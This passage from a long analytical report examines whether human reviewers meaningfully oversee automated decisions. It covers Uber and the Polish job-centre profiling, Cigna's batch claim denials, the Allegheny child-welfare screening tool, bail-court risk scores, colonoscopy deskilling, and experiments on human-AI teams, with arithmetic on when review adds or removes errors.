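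Austria's public employment service, AMS, planned to use an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups by their chances of finding work. Counsellors would have the final say, but Austria's regulator feared that they would simply adopt the algorithm's result, and in 2020 it ordered AMS to stop using the system from 2021. A court overturned the order that December because the counsellors made the decisions and had instructions on how to use the score. Three years later Austria's highest administrative court set that ruling aside, following the reasoning in SCHUFA, and sent the case back. The regulator's order did not include a fine, and it was based on a prediction of how counsellors would behave.

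Regulators have reason to prefer cases with no human involved, because these are easier to prove. A regulator can use logs to show that an account was closed automatically within a second of a fraud signal. To show that a reviewer was a formality, the regulator needs evidence from inside the company, such as how often the reviewer disagreed and whether disagreeing had consequences at work. A company that adds a hurried reviewer therefore becomes harder to prosecute, even if the reviewer changes no decisions.

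The Amsterdam ruling limits this advantage because the court expected the company to supply the evidence. The Dutch authority moved in the same direction in March 2025, when it consulted on draft guidance under which reviewers must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use that authority when a case calls for it, as PPC Land reports. A company whose reviewers had approved 10,000 suspensions in a row could find this difficult to satisfy, unless the software really was that accurate.

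Regulators also rarely open an investigation without a complaint, and a survey by the Dutch authority found that nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention. Unions and campaigning organisations supported the Uber cases and could spend years on them. A single rejected loan applicant usually has no such help, which may be one reason so much of the enforcement record concerns app workers.

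### What companies changed

Companies that break the rule can comply by hiring reviewers, redesigning the process or no longer making the decision. Deliveroo stopped ranking riders for shifts, so no human had to take over the ranking. Foodinho kept its scoring system and still did not provide adequate human intervention three years after the first order.

Uber is the most likely example of a company that added human reviewers. The Dutch authority accepts that the violations have ended, and Uber says its current safeguards include "human reviews" and a chance to appeal, according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). But Uber's statement gives no figures for how many reviewers it employs, how long they spend on a case or how often they lift a block. Uber also told the Amsterdam judges that it had meaningful human review, and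 they found otherwise for three of four drivers.

It is difficult to credit the fine with these changes, because Uber ended the practices years before the penalty, while the French complaint and the Amsterdam cases were under way. Public criticism or the prospect of the Platform Work Directive may have mattered as much as those proceedings. Deliveroo likewise changed its system before either the court or the Garante ruled against it. A pending case may be enough to make a company reconsider, but the company then decides how to respond, and it can remove a contested process instead of paying people to take part in it.

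## What reviewers do in deployed systems

The Amsterdam judges had to decide whether Uber's reviewers had any influence, apparently without knowing how often the reviewers rejected a fraud signal. More detailed records from a few other organisations have become public through ministry statistics, leaked spreadsheets and research on administrative data. Reviewers changed almost nothing in some of these organisations and a good deal in others, where the changes were sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

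### Clerks in Polish job centres

Between May 2014 and June 2019, job centres across Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, such as training and subsidised jobs. Those in profile I, whom the software rated as most employable, could get less. About a third of the unemployed were in profile III, and most of them got nothing in practice because the special programmes meant for them hardly existed.

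The software scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as the person's age and time out of work, came from existing records, and a clerk entered the other 16 during an interview. The software then recommended a profile, but ministry policy left the final decision to the clerk.

Polish clerks changed 0.58 per cent of the results when profiling unemployed people, according to a 2015 labour ministry document cited in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska). *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) cites later research and puts corrections at "below 4 per cent". The two figures may cover different periods. More than two million Poles were unemployed when the ministry began designing the system in 2012, and at the start everyone on the register had to be profiled. If clerks profiled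 two million people, they would have changed about 11,600 results at the lower rate and fewer than 80,000 at the higher one.

The clerks knew that they could disagree, since 49.3 per cent of them had changed a profile at least once. But changing a recommendation took more work than accepting it, because the clerk had to type a justification. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded every change, and the ministry could check these records. Clerks were short of time too, with an average of 234 unemployed people each in 2014. That December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 more than two thirds took four minutes or less.

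The override rate also misses much of what the clerks did, because a clerk who chose the answers with a profile in mind had no need to override the result. The question about obstacles to finding work had 22 possible answers, and homelessness was not among them. One clerk told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that for a homeless person she might tick "too much competition", or a lack of job-seeking skills if the problem was hygiene. Some clerks made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), by the legal scholar Jędrzej Niklas, reports that many clerks accepted the computer's result, while others treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment or adjusted it to what the person wanted.

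The software's accuracy cannot explain why clerks changed so little, either. The ministry had tuned the formula to put 60 per cent of people in profile II and 20 per cent in each of the others, and had done no statistical analysis of what help people needed. It later changed these targets to 70 and 15 per cent. By its own estimate, this moved more than a tenth of the unemployed, a group of "hundreds of thousands of people", to a different profile. The people with most control over the system were therefore officials who adjusted a secret formula, and an unemployed person could never meet them or argue with them.

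*Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020) reports a 2016 ministry survey of 327 Polish job centres, in which 44.6 per cent said profiling did not help them target assistance better and 87.8 per cent objected to the list of services each profile allowed. Poland's state auditors found that in most of the centres they inspected, unemployed people had trouble understanding some of the profiling questions, which could have led to wrong profiles. Staff accepted nearly every recommendation even though they evidently did not agree with the system. Much of their complaint, however, was about the services rather than how people were sorted.

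The scheme ended after a court ruling, not through human oversight. In June 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal struck down the provision behind the profiling rules because a statute must specify what personal data the state may process, and the ministry had done this by regulation. In its judgment, *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), the Tribunal found nothing unconstitutional in the lack of a separate appeal against a profile. The judgment also records a warning from the Polish data protection authority that the law did not rule out purely automatic assignment. Parliament abolished profiling in 2019.

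### Doctors at Cigna

In many American states, an insurer's doctor must review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's doctors signed denials without opening the patients' files. According to ProPublica, which investigated Cigna with The Capitol Forum, an algorithm called PXDX checked whether the company accepted each test or procedure for the patient's diagnosis. If it did not, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed the denials in batches.

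The figure of 1.2 seconds per case is an average from internal Cigna documents, covering more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022. The doctors spent about 100 hours on all of them, when five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..." One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had handled.

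Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews happened after treatment, so nobody went without care. But Alan Muney, the doctor who designed the system, confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He defended the system as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna already had the right to refuse.

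Nobody outside the company knows the override rate, because it is unclear how many of the claims that went through the system were approved. The time per decision is more informative, because a doctor cannot exercise medical judgment in 1.2 seconds, whatever share of the claims they approve. But the timing does not show that the denials were wrong. A simple check of codes may often give the right answer, and ProPublica had no error rate for the system.

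Appeals are also a poor measure of errors. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal, and former employees said the company knew that many people would rather pay a bill of a few hundred dollars than fight it. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, contested a $350 bill for a vitamin D test. Cigna's second reviewer upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency, which the test was meant to find. An outside doctor who read the file decided in his favour seven months after the test.

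Processing a denial in the ordinary way could cost Cigna a few hundred dollars, so it had found it cheaper to pay small claims without question. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list, and estimated that this would produce 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. An ordinary review would probably have cost more than that, so these denials would save money only if nobody did the review. The duty to involve a doctor had protected patients by making denials expensive, which is the friction role in Crootof and colleagues' list. Batch signing removed that expense while keeping the doctor's name on the letter.

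State regulators told ProPublica that the practice, as described, would be hard to reconcile with their rules. California's SB 1120 has since specified what the doctor must consider. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a class action over the system, to go ahead.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

A company accused of rubber-stamping can reply that its reviewers change few decisions because the software is rarely wrong, and the override rate cannot show whether this is true. In each of the two systems below, reviewers override 0.58 per cent of 10,000 decisions, which is the Polish rate.

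| | Accurate software, careful reviewer | Poor software, careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 58 | 2,000 |
| Wrong outputs the reviewer corrects | 58 | 58 |
| Errors that remain | 0 | 1,942 |
| Override rate | 0.58% | 0.58% |

More generally, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer changes, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes by mistake. If every output is simply right or wrong, and every override reverses it, the override rate is

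*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

An observer cannot work out the three numbers from this total alone. A high rate is as ambiguous as a low one, because it may consist mostly of mistakes. The reviewer reduces the number of errors only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*.

This condition becomes harder to meet as software improves. Suppose the reviewer catches half of all wrong outputs. If the software is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the reviewer does more good than harm as long as they spoil fewer than one in eight correct outputs. If it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, they must spoil fewer than about one in 200. Few people are that selective, so a reviewer who once improved the decisions can start to make them worse, even if their own performance stays the same. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but preventing a few disastrous ones may be worth many small mistakes.

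The most useful extra evidence comes from having a second person, who has not seen the software's answer, judge a random sample of cases, including those the reviewer accepted. If that person disagrees with 20 per cent of the accepted profiles and is right about most of them, the first reviewer was not paying attention or was not free to act. An organisation can also plant known errors, as in the experiments that Langer and colleagues describe.

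Logs of time spent and files opened can show that a reviewer skipped a case, but they can't confirm a review took place, because a file can be left open unread. Comparing reviewers helps if the organisation assigns cases at random. If one reviewer changes 10 per cent of results and a colleague with the same mix of cases changes none, at least one of them is getting many cases wrong. It also matters whether disagreeing with the system places a burden on the reviewer, such as the written justification in Poland.

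Regulators have begun to define oversight by its results. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025), a technical report from the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, calls oversight "meaningful" if it improves the quality of the system's decisions, and lists auditing and sampling among the methods for achieving it. By this definition, an organisation cannot demonstrate meaningful oversight with an override rate alone. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares unsupported claims about a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, and proposes surveys of how often people override AI systems and how often they defer to them. Such surveys would supply missing data, but unless they also measured who was right, they would not show whether people improved the decisions.

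### Call screeners in Allegheny County

Outsiders seldom know which of a deployed system's outputs were wrong, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers find out.

When someone calls Allegheny County's hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, screeners have seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates the risk that the county will later remove the child from home. County policy leaves the decision with staff, but for the highest scores an investigation is the default, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise.

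For a time the tool miscalculated some of its input data, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used this accident as a natural experiment. They calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They were not simply ignoring the tool, since their decisions changed after the county introduced it.

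The overrides were concentrated where the tool had erred, which is much better evidence of attentive review than a high override rate would be. The evidence is limited because the corrected score is itself only a prediction, and the screeners may also have been right to depart from some correctly calculated scores.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of the county's decisions. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, the screeners said they looked at the family's whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's weaknesses.

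A smaller gap does not by itself mean better decisions, because the screeners could have narrowed it by missing children in danger. The effect on accuracy is also hard to measure. The tool predicts removals from home, and the county is unlikely to remove a child whose case it never investigates, so a decision not to investigate can look correct even if the child was in danger. Still, the screeners clearly changed the outcome for a large number of families, in a direction that many people would consider fairer.

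*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green 2021) argues that people cannot do the oversight these policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore legitimize flawed algorithms. Poland fits both parts of this argument. Allegheny County's results count against a strong version of it, because the county's screeners did manage to oversee a faulty algorithm at least some of the time. The fault itself, however, lends some support to Green's view that agencies should have to justify a system before they adopt it.

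A likely reason the screeners intervened when the Polish clerks did not is that the screeners had information of their own. They knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records, so they could form a view before or alongside the score. A Polish clerk had a few minutes to fill in a form whose scoring was secret, and Cigna's doctors did not see a file. Extra work and scrutiny from above can't fully explain the difference, since an override could bring both in either place.

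The reviewers' profession probably matters as well. The screeners had been assessing risk to children long before the tool arrived. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) lists professionalism, policy, organisation and technology as the four kinds of factor that shaped oversight in the Polish job centres. There are too few cases to tell how much each contributes. But a law that requires a human reviewer usually specifies only the policy, and lets the employer decide how much information, time and independence the reviewer gets.

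### Judges who override a risk score

Bail judges have the independence that the Polish clerks lacked. In many American courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit another offence if released before trial, and recommends release or detention. The judge makes the decision and can reject the recommendation.

It is hard to tell whether the judges' overrides help, because when a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have missed a court date. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a 2023 working paper, the economists Angelova, Dobbie and Yang addressed this problem by studying a court that assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Each judge saw a similar mix of defendants, so the stricter judges detained people of a kind that the more lenient ones released. The economists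 used what happened to the people released by lenient judges to estimate how others would have behaved. They then compared each judge's record with what the algorithm would have achieved alone.

Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The successful judges seemed to use more relevant information the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking but uninformative events.

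These judges would pass the usual tests of meaningful human involvement. They have authority, legal training and access to the case, and they plainly use their power to disagree. A regulator who looked only at their overrides would see active oversight, although most of them made the decisions worse. However, judges may legitimately care about more than accuracy. A judge who releases a single parent despite a high score may accept a greater risk of a missed hearing to keep a family together, and the study's measure would count that as a mistake if the parent failed to appear.

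The contrast between the two groups of judges suggests choosing reviewers by their record. A court could publish how each judge's overrides turn out, or give more discretion to judges who have done well. No law described so far requires reviewers to be chosen this way. The EU AI Act requires them to be competent, but an employer would normally show this with qualifications and training, which all the judges had.

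The bail study shows a drawback of preserving human influence. The judges have real power over the outcome, as people worried about disempowerment think humans should, but most of them jail more defendants, or allow more missed hearings and new offences, than the algorithm would. A legislature might still accept this in criminal justice, where the public has strong reasons to want a person who can answer for the decision. It would be harder to defend in cancer screening, where patients mainly want an accurate result.

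### Whether the reviewer stays competent

As Bauer warned, a reviewer who catches errors today may lose the ability to do so. *The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 World Economic Forum article, gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, may stop noticing what a draft has left out. The article has no field data on this loss of skill, but a study of Polish hospitals does.

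During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in 2025 by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, followed four centres that began using such software in late 2021. Doctors there then did some examinations with the software and some without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after.

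Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 unaided examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 unaided examinations. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

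The study did not assign doctors at random to use AI, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the workload or the kind of patient. Its figures give some reason to suspect this, because the detection rate in the 734 examinations with AI after the change was 25.3 per cent, lower than even the unaided rate before. Most earlier trials had found that such software raises detection. If it did so here too, the later patients probably had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors were doing worse for reasons unrelated to the software. The result is worrying enough to justify a larger, randomised study, but it is weaker evidence than the headline figure suggests.

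If the effect is real, it is worrying for laws that require human involvement, because these doctors were much more involved than most reviewers. They held the instrument, examined the bowel themselves and made every decision, while the software only pointed out suspicious areas. A rule that a doctor must perform each colonoscopy would not have prevented the effect, because doctors were already performing them.

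The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without AI, just as pilots must sometimes fly without autopilot. But after the software arrived, the doctors in the study still did almost half of their examinations without it, and their unaided detection rate fell anyway. Either much of the fall had another cause, or alternating between working with and without AI is not enough to maintain a reviewer's skill. An employer could find out which by regularly testing its reviewers' unaided performance, but neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor Article 14 of the AI Act expressly requires such tests.

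## Controlled experiments on human review

Researchers can seldom tell from the records of job centres, insurers and bail courts which decisions were wrong. They can in experiments, because they either know the right answer beforehand or decide at random who sees the software's advice.

People who work with automated advice can show automation bias or its opposite, algorithm aversion, which makes them reject correct outputs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of it. The AI Act mentions only automation bias, but algorithm aversion can do as much damage.

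### People and software, apart and together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together performed. The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

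People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

A legislature considering whether to require a human reviewer needs to know whether adding a person would improve decisions the software can already make alone. The 2024 analysis comes close to answering this by separating the experiments according to whether the person or the AI did better alone. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54), but when the person was better, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). This fits the previous section's point that a reviewer who once improved decisions can start to make them worse as the software gets better.

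One of the pooled studies shows this with two tasks that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate software.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

To raise accuracy from 73 to 90 per cent on the birds, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 mistakes the AI made. On the hotel reviews, they replaced more right answers with wrong ones than the reverse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software. If they are right, telling reviewers to be vigilant will not make up for a lack of skill.

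Tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, as most legal review does, produced a loss (*g* = −0.27). Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, produced a gain small enough to be due to chance.

Most of the AI in these experiments predated today's language models. The same researchers have since built a pipeline in which AI agents search for new experiments on generative AI, read them and extract the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the pipeline's results as of 26 October, from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the two intervals overlap, so it may not have grown.

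The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage of the pipeline. They included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models are probably weaker than those companies now use. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of studies found effects in the same direction, so it is hard to argue that newer AI has solved the problem.

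### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, on whether professionals correct discriminatory advice. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a borrowed sum to pay back. The researchers used the results to train software that predicted how well an applicant would work or repay. They made a "generic" version that used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, and a "fair" version that ignored both characteristics.

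In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made 12 choices between two of these applicants. About a third had no software, a third had the fair version, and a third had the generic version. Their pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen performed.

Without software, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the generic version, they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair version removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair version than the generic one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the latter might lead them to discriminate.

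The professionals often overrode the software. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following it. They overrode the fair software partly to suit their own preferences, and they still let the discriminatory software change whom they chose. Reviewers can evidently override software often enough to lose the benefit of its accuracy without removing its bias.

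The experiment slightly favoured discrimination, because the researchers paid professionals for good predictions and the generic models were about 92 per cent accurate, compared with about 85 per cent for the fair ones. But real recruiters have much the same incentive. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair. Only 13 volunteers took part in these interviews and the related workshops, but what they said fits the results. Article 14 of the AI Act expects overseers to protect fundamental rights, but they may have no reason to use their power to do so if their employer rewards something else.

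A University of Washington experiment produced similar results with simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five had equal credentials, and names and affiliations signalled the candidates' race. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants' choices tended to mirror whatever bias the researchers had built into the advice. Bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations.

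Other experiments suggest that people follow advice selectively. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to assess teachers using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Participants trusted the prediction no more when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. In a second experiment, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

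These participants were ordinary members of the public. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with civil servants, they did not find the selective pattern. They suggest that officials had become more careful after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm. If so, a public scandal may improve oversight more than a training course does.

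In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested a mock predictive policing system with Dutch police officers and found that they trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional judgment. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Officers like these can stop a bad recommendation, but they will also ignore a good one that conflicts with a prejudice. This is mildly encouraging for someone worried about disempowerment, since the officers were still deciding for themselves.

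### Judges with and without a risk score

The bail study in the previous section used differences between lenient and strict judges to estimate what the algorithm would have achieved. The statistician Kosuke Imai and his colleagues instead ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. For each arrested person, they randomly determined whether the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on age and criminal history, along with a recommendation to demand cash bail or release the person without it.

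*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. Judges agreed with the recommendation in about 70 per cent of cases without seeing it and about 75 per cent after seeing it. The difference of 5.6 percentage points is statistically significant but quite small for a tool meant to guide the decision. Seeing the recommendation also did not detectably change the share of wrong decisions, meaning bail for someone who would have behaved well without it or release without bail for someone who would not have behaved well.

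The researchers also estimated that the score by itself would have made more mistakes than the judges about who would miss court or commit a violent offence, mainly because it recommended bail for too many people who would have done neither. A language model they tried in place of the judge also did worse than the judges, but that result dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models.

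This counts against any general rule that judges should defer to algorithms. It also seems to conflict with Angelova and her colleagues' finding that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the two studies covered different courts, tools and measures of success, so both can be right. The Dane County figures are also interim and cover only one county.

A second trial covered 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges decided from a file containing the charges, the police officer's sworn account and any criminal history they looked up, with no hearing and nothing from the defendant. Figures in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) imply that, when the score favoured release, judges still demanded cash bail in about 80 per cent of cases if they could not see the score and about 72 per cent if they could.

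The score changed some decisions, but judges still rejected most recommendations to release. Dyevre's *Man and Machine* (2026) reviews this literature and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges have secure jobs and professional standing, and no manager monitors how many recommendations they reject. A clerk or warehouse supervisor who reviews software's recommendations may behave quite differently.

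### When review removes more errors than it adds

As the previous section showed, review reduces the number of errors only if *ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*. Here *e* is the software's error rate, *d* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly reverses.

Suppose a ride-hailing company's fraud detector makes 1,000 decisions, and the reviewer catches 40 per cent of its errors and wrongly reverses 3 per cent of its correct outputs. This is fairly good by the standards of these experiments. The last column shows how low *f* must be for the review to break even.

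| Error rate | Errors before review | Fixed | Added | Errors after review | Highest tolerable *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 | 10% |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 27 | 87 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 35.7 | 0.4% |

This reviewer stops being useful when the software's error rate falls below *f*/(*d* + *f*), or about 7 per cent.

Reviewers probably behave differently depending on how good the software is, which the table does not account for. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more automation bias errors when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, reports a field experiment with a recruitment firm in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés with algorithmic recommendations of differing quality.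 Recruiters with the better algorithm put in less effort and judged the applicants less accurately than those with the worse one.

Rarity has a similar effect even without AI. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage scans. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. Later work by Wolfe's group found that this was mostly because people became less willing to report a target, which also led to fewer false alarms.

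If reviewers of software react in the same way, *d* and *f* will both fall as the software improves. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct outputs in a row will probably approve the next one whether it is right or wrong. This is less harmful than one would expect from the bottom row of the table, because someone who reverses nothing adds no errors. But the company is paying for a review that changes nothing, as with the job centre clerks in Poland.

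There are three good replies to this arithmetic. The first is that some errors are more serious than others. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the reviewer in the example still does more good than harm if each error they fix matters more than 7.4 times as much as each one they add. English lawyers traditionally hold that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Applying that ratio to fraud accusations would justify keeping the reviewer until the software's error rate fell to about 0.7 per cent. This reply is strongest where the law requires review only of decisions that go against the person, as California does for insurers' denials, because a patient may miss an operation if a mistaken denial stands, whereas a mistaken reversal costs the insurer money.

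Another response is to review fewer cases. Suppose the software makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, but 40 of them are among the 100 cases it is least sure about. A reviewer who looks only at those 100 fixes 16 errors and adds about two, so the total falls from 50 to about 36. Reviewing all 1,000 would have raised it to 58.5. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gives this some support, since combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways too. Selective review would fit the oversight duty in Article 14 of the AI Act, but it fits badly with rules that require a human to make every decision, such as Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive.

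The software's error rate can also jump. If a bridge closes and the fraud detector starts to misjudge 30 per cent of trips, the same reviewer fixes 120 errors per 1,000 trips and adds 21. This supports employing someone to notice the change and stop the software, but that person need not approve each case while the software is working well.

These replies mean that the accuracy argument will weaken more slowly, but it will still weaken. If software keeps improving, and its errors become rarer and harder for people to recognise, fewer and fewer decisions will benefit from a human check. The other reasons for requiring a person do not depend on *e*. A driver still has an interest in being heard, and the public still has an interest in having someone who can answer for a decision or refuse to carry it out. A legislature that wants to protect those interests will have to argue for them directly,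 and perhaps accept some additional errors in return.

### What makes reviewers catch more

Training is the remedy that appears most often in laws, and the best recent evidence for it is encouraging but confounded. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the American military academy West Point to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile in ten seconds or less. The cadets then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

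Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching about AI helped its cadets. But the cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent right in practice rounds, while the public got 52 per cent, barely above chance. Someone who knows the answer has little reason to follow bad advice, so the difference may reflect skill at the task rather than understanding of AI.

The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers said that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the advice was no more likely to be correct when the adviser was described as tested. Such a label is usually informative outside the laboratory, but the result still shows that a supplier's assurances can influence even fairly sceptical reviewers.

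Information about the software seems to affect reviewers more than reminders of their duty. In an experiment on selecting job applicants, people checked the underlying data more thoroughly after a warning that the system could make errors. Telling them that they were responsible for the decision had no such effect. The result supports Article 14's requirement that overseers stay aware of automation bias, and gives reason to doubt that liability alone will make them careful.

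Explanations have a mixed record. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 one, people gained more from AI when it came with explanations, but the gain was measured against people working alone, so it does not show that they caught more of the AI's errors. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice. Walter (2023) cites another experiment, by Biermann and colleagues, in which participants could not identify or improve incorrect recommendations. He argues that the law should rely on human overseers in a given case only if someone has shown that they prevent harm in that case.

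Making people think before they see the software's answer works better against automation bias than explaining the answer, but it can also make them less likely to accept correct answers. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that forced people to engage, for example by asking for their own decision first. The forced designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more, but participants disliked them most. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. In the formula, deciding first therefore raises both *d* and *f*. This suits software that errs fairly often, but it may do harm when errors are rare.

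More time also helps. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that people who had longer to decide were less anchored to the AI's suggestion. Workshops in which academics checked AI-graded student tests illustrate how little time an employer might allow. The academics had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or under 15 seconds each. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) report that many tried to check every answer and found this both ineffective and frustrating. The workshops did not measure how many errors people caught, but they suggest that a reviewer with too many cases needs a strategy for choosing among them, and is unlikely to have one unless somebody provides it.

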